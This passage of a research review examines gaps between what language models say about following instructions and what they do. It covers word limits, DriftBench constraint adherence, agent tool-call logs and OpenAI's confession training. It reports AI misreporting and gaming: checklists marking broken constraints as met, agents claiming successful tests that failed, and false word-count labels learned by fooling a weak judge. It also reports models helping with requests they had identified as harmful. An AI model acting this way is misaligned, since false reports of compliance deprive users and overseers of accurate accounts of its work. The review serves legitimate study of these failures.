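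A token cap is even less suitable for controlling length on these models than on older ones, because thinking counts towards the cap. If the cap is just large enough for a 100-word summary, the model could reach it before starting the summary.

For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives separate advice on the length of conversation and documents. The model often writes longer files than earlier models did, so developers who want shorter ones need to add a further instruction to match the length to the task. Anthropic's general guide also recommends telling Claude what to do instead of what to avoid, which agrees with Zhan and colleagues' results for negatively worded length requests. The companies don't publish compliance rates alongside this advice, so it is hard to know how much following it would improve compliance.

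### Why a count helps when counting practice did not

*LARFT* found that training models to count the words in finished texts made almost no difference to how well they followed length instructions, whereas the counter used by Xiao and colleagues cut misses on word targets by half or more. These results are compatible if models lack a usable count while they write. The counter puts the count in the text, where the model can read it, and the prompt explains what it is for.

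This is good evidence for the measurement explanation, because compliance improved without any change to the models' training. It doesn't rule out a preferred length. A model that tends to write 140 words may do so when it can only estimate roughly how much it has written, but stop sooner when the text includes a count of 97. The count would then be correcting for a preference as well as a bad estimate.

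Neither possibility explains why models say they will meet a requested length, and none of these experiments recorded what the models said about length. Poor measurement can explain why a model asked for 100 words writes 140. It doesn't explain why the model confidently promises 100, because a model that can't reliably measure its output has good reason to say only "about 100 words".

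## Conversation studies: restating a rule while breaking it

A standing instruction, such as a 50-word limit on every answer, allows a cleaner test than a promise about a single summary. Researchers can ask the model to restate the rule, which helps to rule out forgetting, and can compare its later answers with its earlier ones. A model that has kept to the limit five times can evidently write short answers, so poor counting alone wouldn't explain why it stops.

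A model's input normally includes the whole conversation so far, including the length rule. The rule drops out only if the conversation outgrows the context window, the largest amount of text the model can process at once. Otherwise, "forgetting" can only mean failing to find or use a rule that is still in the input.

### Compliance over long conversations

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves et al., 2026) simulated conversations with 50 user messages each. It took its rules from real chat logs and gives "Answer in at most 100 words" as an example of a rule that suits many topics. When the user set one rule at the start, the share of answers that obeyed it fell by 26 percent on average between the first answer and the last. When the user set three rules at the start, the share that obeyed all of them fell by 38 percent, and when the user added the three rules one at a time, it fell by 63 percent.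 For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the 11 models, the share fell by no more than 12 percent with a single rule.

When the user replaced the old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to about its original level, even 40 messages into the conversation. A long conversation therefore doesn't by itself stop a model from following a rule.

Canaverde and colleagues didn't ask the models to restate the rules. They dropped the oldest messages when a conversation outgrew a model's context window, so in some conversations the original rule may have been missing from the model's input. They also used a language model to judge compliance, which is a weak way to check a word limit, and they don't report results for length rules separately.

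Xu and colleagues tested rules, such as keeping a reply's length within a range, in conversations of four to ten user messages. They found that models followed a rule from the first message as often as one from the latest message. These conversations were shorter than the 50-message ones, and the researchers had prepared all the earlier replies. In the 50-message conversations, each model continued from its own answers, so an answer that broke the rule could have served as an example for the next.

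*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of a sycophancy test, reports the length of models' second replies. With no format rule, Llama-3.1-8B's second reply had a median length of 483 characters. A strict format rule cut this to one character when placed in the second message, but only to 284 when placed in the first. Qwen3-4B's replies shrank to about one character in both cases. Llama may have applied the earlier rule only to its first answer, though its second was still much shorter than without a rule.

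Answers can also change length during a conversation without a limit. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, the average answer shrank from 86 characters on the first attempt to 57 on the tenth. The paper contrasts this with an earlier study in which answers grew. A test of a standing length limit therefore needs a comparison conversation without the limit.

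### How DriftBench works

DriftBench checks whether models can restate the rules, which these studies do not. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) uses it to test seven models on designing research studies. Each of the 38 research briefs sets an objective, five to eight hard constraints and three to five "banned moves". One brief, for a study of vaccine hesitancy and measles in US counties, excludes counties with fewer than 10,000 residents and bans adding a simulation of how the disease spreads. The rules concern the design of the study, not the length of the answer.

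Each model worked on each brief under four conditions, twice per condition:

- **Single-shot:** The model writes one proposal.
- **Neutral:** The model writes a proposal, receives the message "Continue" four times, and then writes a final version.
- **Pressure:** The four middle messages ask for improvements, such as "Make it more novel and more publishable, but keep it feasible."
- **Checkpointed:** The pressure messages are the same, but the model also has to review the brief after the second and fourth turns.

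The instructions tell the model to refuse any improvement that would break a hard constraint, so the later requests don't give it permission to drop one.

After each of the first five turns, the software copies the conversation and, in the copy, prompts the model to reproduce the objective, hard constraints and banned moves word for word. The main conversation continues without this exchange, so it can't act as a reminder. The brief is still in the model's input, so the check shows whether the model can find and repeat the rules, not whether it has memorised them.

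Another language model, the judge, scores the final proposal from 0 to 4 for adherence to the hard constraints. A 4 means the proposal fully and explicitly respects all of them, a 3 means it stretches one or handles it ambiguously, and a 2 means it clearly violates one.

### The knows-but-violates rate

A pressure run counts as "knows but violates" if it meets both of these conditions:

1. In the restatement after turn 5, the model reproduces at least 80 percent of the hard constraints and banned moves.
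2. The judge scores the final proposal below 4 for adherence.

The knows-but-violates rate is the number of such runs divided by the number of pressure runs. Kruthof calculated it with two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

| Model | Rate, Opus 4.6 as judge | Rate, GPT-5.4 as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
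| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

Every pressure run met the restatement condition. Some Gemini 3.1 Pro runs first appeared to fail it, but only because an output limit had cut the restatements short, and they passed when Kruthof reran them with a higher limit. The rate is therefore the share of pressure runs in which the judge found some fault with adherence. Since all the models could repeat the rules, differences between them reflect how well they complied.

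Forgetting is a poor explanation for these failures because the conversations had only six turns and filled at most 6.3 percent of a model's context window.

### How much depends on the judge

GPT-5.4 scored the same proposals about half a point lower than Opus. Most proposals scored 3 or 4, on either side of the cutoff, so a half-point shift moves many of them across it. The original April 2026 version of the paper gave a single range of 8 to 99 percent. The revised version gives a range for each judge and withdraws the claim that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the worst model, because the two judges ranked different models last.

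Opus also judged most of the failures to be mild, giving 91 percent of the knows-but-violates runs a 3, which means that the proposal stretched a rule or left its compliance unclear. GPT-5.4 scored a third of these runs below 3, and when the prompt told the judge to be sceptical, 87 percent scored below 3.

The effect of pressure depends much less on the judge. The average adherence score fell from 3.77 in the single-shot condition to 3.45 under pressure with Opus as judge, and from 3.24 to 2.90 with GPT-5.4. But in the main scoring, where GPT-5.4 judged Sonnet and Opus judged the others, a third of the single-shot proposals scored below 4, compared with 53 percent under pressure. Much of what the knows-but-violates rate counts can therefore happen without a conversation.

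Four people, including Kruthof, checked 110 proposals without knowing which model or condition had produced them. Each proposal had three raters. The raters found a clear violation in 2 of 26 single-shot proposals and 15 of 41 pressure proposals. They and a judge model both made the same 486 constraint checks. The people found problems in 61 and called 27 of those outright violations, while the judge model found problems in 26 and called none of them outright violations.

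The raters differed widely in strictness. In one set of 55 proposals, the strictest flagged 86 violations and the most lenient 31. The raters also did not see the model's closing checklist of constraints, but the judges did. Kruthof notes that this may explain part of the difference between raters and judges. If so, the models' claims of compliance made the judges more lenient.

### Checklists that always show success

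DriftBench's instructions required a checklist at the end of every answer, which is the benchmark's closest equivalent to writing "(100 words)" under a summary. In the pressure and checkpointed runs of five commercial models, the judge found 282 cases in which the final proposal stretched or broke a hard constraint. The model listed that constraint in its checklist in 229 of these cases. It marked the constraint as met in 223 and gave no verdict in the other six.

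The models never marked a constraint as broken, even when the proposal had broken it, so their checklists didn't show whether a proposal complied. GLM-4-9B-Chat's word counts had the same problem because they repeated the requested number.

Kruthof presents one run on the measles brief in detail. In its first proposal, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed the minimum county population from 10,000 to 1,000, and it kept the wrong figure in every later version. After turn 5, it reproduced the original rule exactly, including the 10,000 figure, but then wrote a final checklist that gave the minimum as 1,000 and marked it as met.

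This run illustrates the say–do gap, but the error appeared before the first request for improvements, so pressure can't have caused it. The model also gave the limit as 1,000 in its restatements after turns 2 and 4. Perhaps it miscopied the number once and then mostly copied from its own proposals instead of the brief. If something similar happens with length, one 200-word answer under a 50-word limit could make another more likely.

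### Do reminders help?

Reminding a model of a rule should help a great deal if the model has lost track of it. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Drift No More?* by telling models to rewrite a passage as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and in 100 to 200 words. Over eight turns, the user asked for a more conversational style, a personal anecdote and further changes that conflicted with the original rules. In some runs, a message after the early turns restated those rules.

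Dongre and colleagues print an example with a limit of 100 to 130 words, but it appears to be an illustration rather than a transcript. Llama-3.1-8B's answers are labelled as having 118, 170 and 160 words, then 125 after a reminder at turn 4, which would put the last answer back within the limit. The printed texts are much shorter than their labels. The answer labelled 170 words has about 35, and the one after the reminder includes the sentence "Reminder restores concise academic style and structure." Dongre and colleagues don't report how often models met the word limit with or without reminders.

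The study measured how far each model's next-token probabilities differed from those of GPT-4.1, the reference model. On the writing task, this difference tended to level off instead of growing with every turn. Reminders lowered the level from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B but raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama-3.1-70B. In a second task, models played customers with fixed goals, and reminders of those goals reduced the average difference by 6 to 12 percent. Another model rated how well they stuck to their goals, and with reminders the ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. Reminders evidently change what models write, but these measures don't show that reminders restore compliance with a word limit.

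The checkpointed runs in DriftBench measure compliance more directly, and the benefit of checkpoints varied by model. Qwen3-235B's knows-but-violates rate fell from 55 to 36 percent, while Llama-3.3-70B's fell only from 93 to 92 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's stayed at 25 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate, with GPT-5.4 as judge, fell from 99 to 87 percent. An output limit had cut off many of Sonnet's proposals, and among the complete ones, the rate fell from 26 of 26 to 11 of 20.

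Kruthof also had a second model watch the conversation and name any broken constraint before the next message. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 76 to 50 percent, but the three other models tested showed no detectable improvement. Reminders often make little difference, probably because the models could already repeat the rules without them.

### Rules that keep working after the user withdraws them

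Zhu (2026), in *Dead Text or Binding Clause?*, studied the reverse failure, in which a model follows a rule that no longer applies. In the study's programming tasks, the user asked for several extra functions that do nothing, then withdrew one of the requests. The model received all the user's messages and wrote one program. Qwen3-8B still included the withdrawn function in 1 percent of programs when the user had made two such requests, 24 percent with five, and 40 percent with eight. Two stronger models never did so in about 600 programs each.

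Sometimes the model wrote in a comment that it had removed the function, but included the function right next to that comment. Its statement about the rule was wrong here too, although the underlying failure was that it obeyed too much rather than too little.

In a separate comparison, a one-sentence note that the request was no longer in force reduced the failures from 13.5 to 8.7 percent, while an irrelevant note of similar length made no detectable difference. When software replaced the whole conversation with a list of the current rules, the failures disappeared, but the software couldn't read the format of 6 percent of the programs.

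Zhu also developed a way to measure whether a rule influences a model at all. The software replaces the rule with neutral text of the same length and checks how much less often the output complies:

influence = compliance with the rule present − compliance with neutral text in its place

Replacing a length limit with neutral text would help show how much the limit affects a model's answers. Suppose a model keeps 90 percent of its answers under 100 words when the user has set that limit, and 88 percent when neutral text replaces it. The limit then accounts for only 2 percentage points of the model's high compliance. The same test late in a conversation would show whether a standing limit had stopped affecting the model's answers or was still shortening them, but not by enough.

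### Why a model might restate a rule and break it

The judge may read the rules more strictly than the model does. This could explain a good part of DriftBench's high rates, since most failures were borderline and the two judges differed so much. It can't easily explain why adherence fell under pressure, because both judges recorded nearly the same fall and human raters, who didn't know the conditions, recorded a larger one. A word limit mostly avoids the problem, because a program can count the words. Nobody seems to have run DriftBench's restatement check with a length limit on each answer, though it would be easy to do.

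Newer requests could also outweigh the rule. The best evidence is a comparison between the pressure condition and a neutral condition with the same number of turns, in which the user only wrote "Continue". With Opus as judge, the rate was higher under pressure than in the neutral condition for Llama-3.3-70B (93 versus 53 percent), Flash-Lite (76 versus 28 percent) and Qwen3-235B (55 versus 24 percent). When Opus scored Flash-Lite's proposals after every turn, most of the fall in adherence came at turn 2, when the user first asked for an improvement.

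A request to "add one more component" competes with a budget limit much as a request for more detail competes with "keep it under 50 words". But models don't always follow the newest request. GPT-5.4's average adherence hardly changed under the same pressure messages, and Qwen3-8B often followed an old request after the user had withdrawn it.

Restating a rule may be easier than applying it. A model can restate "no more than 50 words" by copying a few tokens from its input, but to apply the rule it has to choose what to leave out and when to stop.

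*Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) provides evidence for this explanation. The study uses 816 logic, scheduling and seating puzzles in which the user adds rules over four to ten turns. (Its benchmark is also called Drift-Bench but is unrelated to Kruthof's.) Software records the rules and checks each answer for two kinds of failure: "contradiction", where the recorded rules can't all be true together, and "drift", where the recorded rules are consistent but the answer breaks at least one of them. In the best-performing method, the software reports any problem it finds and lets the model try again. Drift accounted for 98 to 100 percent of the errors that remained.

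The low number of contradictions is expected, because every puzzle has a solution and an accurate record of its rules can't contradict itself. Kawada describes the drift as forgetting, but in this method the software put the record of earlier rules into the model's prompt. The models' results also depended heavily on the type of puzzle. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered 87 percent of scheduling turns correctly but only 36 percent of seating turns, although the seating puzzles ended with slightly fewer rules on average. Forgetting should affect both types about equally, but seating people around a table is harder to work out.

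Difficulty can't fully explain why models break standing instructions, because the models tested by Canaverde and colleagues obeyed a single rule less and less often even though the rule never changed. For a rule such as a word limit, the most likely explanation combines difficulty with the influence of other text. The model can always copy the rule when asked, but while it writes an answer, the latest request and the example of its own earlier answers can outweigh the rule.

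## Agent logs: comparing what was agreed with what was done

An AI agent works partly through tool calls, which are requests to other software to open a file, run a program or load a web page. That software logs each request. If an agent promises to open 50 files one at a time, the log shows whether it did. Researchers can therefore use logs to check whether an agent that agrees to instructions about method then follows them, which may be hard to tell from its answer.

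### Fifty files, one at a time

Shin ran thirteen experiments on instructions of this kind, with 2,031 sessions in total. In the main experiment, six models had to check 50 files, which they could open individually with a reading tool or process many at once with a batch tool. The paper's example instruction is to "open each file individually using the Read tool—no scripts, no agents".

Shin used four versions of the request and ran each ten times per model. The table shows the average percentage of files that the agents opened individually.

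| Model | Default ("check these files") | "Do NOT batch read" | "Deadline tomorrow" | "As a senior auditor" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 93% | 70% | 60% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 48% | 62% |

With the default request, no agent opened any file individually in the 60 sessions. Shin also recorded whether each agent claimed to follow the procedure. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten default sessions and complied in none, so its say–do gap was 100 percentage points. The six models together agreed in at least 90 percent of default sessions, but Shin gives a separate agreement figure only for Claude.

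### What the default request asked for

The zeros are evidence of broken promises only if the default request told the agents to open the files individually, in which case all 60 sessions broke that rule. The paper doesn't print the full prompt and describes the request only as "check these files". By themselves, those words would allow an agent to use the batch tool.

The default version may have stated the rule, because an agent can hardly agree to a procedure nobody has mentioned. But then the effect of the other versions is hard to explain. Mentioning a deadline raised compliance from 0 to 100 percent in three models, even though a deadline is a reason to take the shortcut. The increase would make more sense if the default version omitted the rule or stated it less clearly than the deadline version did.

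There is no such doubt about the explicit ban on batch reading. Under that ban, four of the six models opened 90 to 100 percent of the files individually. Llama opened 10 percent and GPT-4o opened none, although GPT-4o had opened 62 percent when the request mentioned a senior auditor. These are the clearest violations in the study, but the paper doesn't report how often GPT-4o and Llama had agreed to the ban. Claude's agreement is well documented, but it is unclear what rule Claude had received.

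### Which procedures agents follow

Shin also tested four other procedures. The figures are averages over the same six models.

| Procedure | Compliance |
| --- | --- |
| Read each file individually | 0% |
| Find personal data, mask it, then analyse the file | 4% |
| Read three sources individually, compare them, then give a verdict | 20% |
| Read a file and report on it before opening the next | 63% |
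| Record the reason for each decision | 97% |

Shin attributes the pattern to what preference training rewards. Raters see an agent's text, so they can reward the agent for giving reasons, but they can't see whether it masked personal data before starting its analysis. This explanation fits the figures, but no experiment measured what any reward model scores highly. A helpful assistant might also record its reasons without being told to. Replacing the rule with neutral text, as Zhu does, would show how much of the 97 percent is due to the instruction.

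The file-reading figure comes from the default request, so the same doubt applies to it. The personal-data result is better evidence that agents skip steps. Agents left out the masking in 96 percent of sessions, and because this task had no batch tool, they weren't choosing a faster tool over a slower one.

Claude Sonnet 4's compliance rose from 0 percent on plain file reading to 100 percent when it had to report on each file before opening the next. Each report requires the contents of one file, so reading the files individually becomes part of producing the answer. Developers who care about a procedure could therefore ask for some output from every step, although Llama stayed at 0 percent even with the reports required.

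### Removing the shortcut and correcting the agent

When Shin removed the batch tool, average compliance across three models rose from 0 to 75 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini reached 100 percent, so they could open 50 files one by one. But the rise was close to inevitable, because an agent without a batch tool can only open files individually or leave them unread. Llama reached 24 percent, so it presumably left most files unread. Shin suggests that Llama's weights may partly encode a preference for delegating, but stopping early would explain the figure just as well.

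In another experiment, a single correction partway through the session made agents comply in all 30 default sessions. The agents may have been ignoring the rule until then, or they may not have known that the user wanted the files opened individually.

Compliance depended somewhat on where the rule appeared. It was 26 percent when the rule appeared only in a tool's description and 65 percent when the prompt repeated it in several places. Making the batch tool return false results had no detectable effect on how often agents used it.

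Shin also fine-tuned two small models on examples of agents that had followed the procedure. The models then chose the right tool much more often, scoring 67 percent, but never completed the whole procedure. This was a pilot with 24 sessions, too few to show what larger-scale training would do, but it suggests that a model can learn how a compliant session starts without learning to complete it.

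### Does training make the gap inevitable?

Shin argues from a theorem that the gap is "structurally inevitable" when training rewards only text. The theorem uses these quantities:

- y is the text that the agent writes.
- b is what the agent does.
- R(y) is the reward in training, which depends only on the text.
- U(b) is the value to the user, which depends on what the agent does.

It also assumes that the same text can accompany different behaviour. Suppose two agents both write "I have checked all 50 files individually", but only one has done so. They earn the same reward because their text is identical, even though the one that checked the files is more useful. In general, for any policy (a way of responding) that earns the highest possible reward, another policy earns the same reward and serves the user better.

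That much is sound, but it shows only that the reward doesn't distinguish the honest agent from the other one, so training could produce either. To derive a gap between what agents promise and what they do, the proof also assumes that agents will tend to promise the procedure, because raters like such promises, and then do whatever takes the least work. Both assumptions are plausible, since one batch call takes less work than 50 separate ones, but the theorem doesn't prove them. Claude's 100 percent compliance with the explicit ban also shows that a model can follow a procedure after preference training.

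The assumption that training rewards only text is less realistic for current agents, because developers also reward them for results that a program can check. But a weaker form of the argument still holds if the program checks only whether the agent found the errors in the files, because an agent that found them with the batch tool earns the same reward as one that opened every file.

### What readers can tell from the text

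Shin asked ten volunteers to read the text from 29 sessions, without the logs, and decide whether each agent had complied fully, partly or only in words. One volunteer had information about the tool calls, so the main analysis excludes that person. The other nine agreed with each other only slightly more often than expected by chance. Their majority verdict was not correct for any of the 15 sessions in which the agent had complied.

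A score of zero is worse than chance, since raters who picked among the three labels at random would have been right about five times in 15. The raters probably favored one of the wrong labels, perhaps because they suspected every agent. A rater who called every session non-compliant would also have scored zero. The text may still have held clues. Six language models judged the same sessions and were right 40 to 53 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random guessing.

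The second theorem is a stronger claim, that nobody, "human or LLM", will ever be able to detect the gap from text alone. To illustrate its argument with invented numbers, suppose that 80 percent of agents that write "I opened every file individually" really did so, compared with 10 percent of agents that write "I have checked the files". A reader who knew this could learn a lot from the wording. Let B be 1 if the agent complied and 0 if it didn't. The best estimate of B from the text is 0.8 for the first wording and 0.1 for the second.

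The theorem concerns what is left after subtracting that estimate:

D = B − E[B | Y]

Here Y is the text, and E[B | Y] is the average of B among sessions with that text. The theorem is that no analysis of Y can reveal anything about D, the part of the behaviour that the text gives no information about. This limit applies only to D, so the reader can still use the 80 and 10 percent.

The proof also assumes that D is statistically independent of the text. In the example it isn't, because D is either 0.2 or −0.8 with the first wording and either 0.9 or −0.1 with the second. When compliance is either yes or no, the assumption holds only if the text fully determines compliance or if the compliance rate is the same for every text, and in the second case the argument is circular.

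A log is better evidence than an agent's report even if the report contains some information, so the advice to keep and check logs doesn't depend on the theorem.

### Do newer agents do the same?

Shin is the paper's only author, and the six models date from 2024 and 2025. The paper surveys about 75 benchmarks and concludes that none had measured whether agents follow a user's procedure. But *OctoBench* (2026), which came out four months earlier, checks coding agents' recorded actions against a list of rules and detects violations even when the final result looks correct.

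Evidence on more recent agents comes from Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*. They gave 14 systems, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the designs for websites and phone apps and had them build working versions. The instructions for websites told the agents to look at a screenshot, a structure file and a description before writing each page, and to check the page against them afterwards. In the logs:

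- 44.5 percent of runs never opened a screenshot
- 20.9 percent never read a structure file
- 73.0 percent left out the page-by-page check
- 8.3 percent reported that a check had passed after it failed.

In one run, a test script stopped because a program it needed was missing, but the agent reported in its closing message that it had successfully tested the login and the pages.

In a separate comparison, two models used the specified web framework in 88.3 percent of runs. The agents evidently followed an instruction about the product more reliably than instructions about how to work, which agrees with Shin's results. How often they skipped a step also depended on the software around the model. Agents running in OpenAI's Codex never opened a screenshot in 71.1 percent of runs, compared with 21.8 percent for those in Claude Code and Cursor.

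Guo and colleagues didn't record whether the agents had agreed to these steps, so their figures can't be used to measure the gap between what agents agreed to do and what they did. The instructions were also long, and an agent may be more likely to miss one requirement among dozens than to ignore a single rule. But newer models still skip procedures, and some of their reports of success are false.

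### When every agent agrees

In a 2026 study of agents under pressure to break company policy, Kang and colleagues found much smaller gaps than Shin did. They asked the agents about their commitment before each of 96 decisions from twelve regulated fields. The agents then chose from a list of options. A judge model rated the commitment from 1 to 5 and decided whether the final choice complied.

Every commitment in every run scored at least 4, meaning "strong". In the standard condition, the agents then broke policy in these shares of runs:

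| Model | Average commitment score | Runs that broke policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma4-31B | 4.98 | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.94 | 5.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.90 | 6.2% |

Agreement can predict compliance only if it differs between runs that comply and runs that don't. If every agent commits strongly in every run, an operator who gets a strong commitment from GLM should still expect it to break policy about 6 percent of the time, the same rate as before asking.

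Another comparison shows that behaviour can change while the commitments stay strong. In the standard condition, the agents' instructions included a character description ("Rules are non-negotiable") and three invented memories of resisting pressure. Without this material, Gemma's compliance was 5.8 percentage points lower, while the other two models' compliance hardly changed. All the commitments still scored at least 4, so an operator who only asked the agents about their commitment would have missed the change in Gemma.

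If a model writes "Here is a 100-word summary" before every summary, that sentence likewise can't help a user tell which summaries are the right length and which are too long. Asking agents to recall the policy for the particular situation, as Kang and colleagues suggest, might produce more varied answers. But DriftBench asked models to restate specific rules, and every run under pressure also passed that test.

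### Why the gaps differ so much

The agents in both studies nearly always agreed, so the gap was 100 points in one and 3 to 6 in the other almost entirely because of how often they complied. Much of that difference comes from the tasks: choosing the compliant option from a list takes no more work than choosing another, whereas opening 50 files takes 50 tool calls instead of one.

The agents in the policy study also had clear rules. The prompt stated the policy, half the decisions came with an added directive to comply, and the opening question had just warned the agents about pressure. Shin's default request may not have stated its rule at all, so the fairest comparison is with the explicit ban on batch reading, where three of the six models opened 93 to 100 percent of the files as told.

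The two studies also measure behavior differently. Shin used logs of tool calls, while Kang and colleagues used the option that an agent named in its reply. The gap Kang and colleagues report is therefore between a general statement and a more specific one. An agent that names the compliant option might still skip the required steps, so 2.9 to 6.2 percent could understate how often such agents would break policy in practice.

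### Calling a request harmful and helping anyway

A model's judgment of a request can also differ from its response to it. In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) gave five open models two prompts for each of 140 harmful situations, one asking the model to analyse the harm and the other asking for help in causing it. The models clearly identified the harm but also gave substantial help in 4 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the subject. Five closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which Bugaud tested through a commercial product with its own safeguards, helped far less often.

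The models gave their judgments and their help in separate conversations, so they didn't call a request harmful and then assist in the same reply. Many requests for help also presented the task as ordinary engineering or management, and a model may have missed the harm when the prompt didn't point to it. The results suggest that a model that correctly answers a question about conduct won't necessarily act accordingly, just as a model can restate a rule without following it.

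### Training models to confess

If reports about compliance are unreliable because training rewards them for sounding good, a separate reward for accuracy might fix them. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the user as usual.
2. A system message asks for a "confession", a report on that answer.
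3. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.
4. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. This score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

A model that broke a rule therefore loses nothing by admitting it. On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases on average. As worded, this is a share of all answers, not of violations. If, for example, the model had broken instructions in 20 percent of its answers, it would have failed to confess 22 percent of its violations.

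One of the examples involves length. A user asked for a letter from a chef with sentences of 12 and 18 words in turn. In its reasoning, the model noted that exact counts were hard and wrote, "We should approximate but may not be exact." It then put "(12)" or "(18)" after the sentences as if it had counted them. In its confession, it reported that it had failed to meet the word counts. (OpenAI prints the letter in translation, so readers can't check the counts themselves.)

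The model had already noted in its reasoning that the numbers might be wrong, so the false labels were not just a miscount. It left this possibility out of the letter and reported the failure only in the confession.

### How a judge that can't count teaches false labels

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on the training experiment behind this example. The researchers deliberately used a weak judge model to score both the answers and the confessions. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. During training, the model learned to fool the judge by labelling sentences with the requested word counts. The judge became worse at spotting answers that broke the rule, while the confessions became more accurate, until the model confessed to nearly all of its failures.

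The audits of reward models left open whether training can teach a model to make false claims about length. In this experiment it did, because the judge rewarded the claim without being able to check it. The judge was deliberately weak, so the result doesn't show that the same thing happens when commercial models are trained. The labels also came after each sentence, whereas "Here is a 100-word summary" comes before the text, but the mechanism would work for either.

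Barak and colleagues use a programming example to explain why the same weak judge led to honest confessions. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a hard problem properly and a 50 percent chance of fooling the judge, so trying to fool the judge earns more reward on average. A lie in the confession might also succeed half the time, but an honest admission will probably succeed more often because it is easy to write and check. To confess to missing a word count, the model only has to point out one sentence of the wrong length.

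This argument depends on the judge rejecting lies often enough. A judge that can't count may also accept a false confession that every sentence had the right length, and a model that could predict which lies would pass would have less reason to be honest. The model in this experiment learned to admit its failures, but a more capable model might not.

### How far confessions can be trusted

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made little difference when the model hadn't misbehaved, because it already tended to report this correctly. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to name the misbehaviour as the reason it had failed an instruction, rather than say it was unsure. The exception was a test for deliberate underperformance, where the trained model more often admitted giving wrong answers without stating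 its motive.

In many of the tests, a monitoring model was worse at detecting problems with the confession than with the original model's reasoning, though in some it did better with the confession. Barak and colleagues point out that some of these tests measured whether a hint had influenced an answer, which is different from breaking a rule, and that a confession may answer only the questions raised in the request for it.

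Training a model to confess could also change its answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporting in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the main model writes its answer. Developers can then make the reporting as cautious as they like without changing the answers.

OpenAI says that the model usually failed to confess because the instructions were ambiguous or it hadn't detected its mistake. The second problem matters for length, because a model that miscounts its 140-word summary as 100 words has no error to confess. But the model can count the finished text, so a confession should be easier to get right than a promise made before writing.

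A confession also doesn't change the answer it describes. Unless the developer requests the confession and acts on it, the user still receives 140 words under the heading "Here is a 100-word summary".
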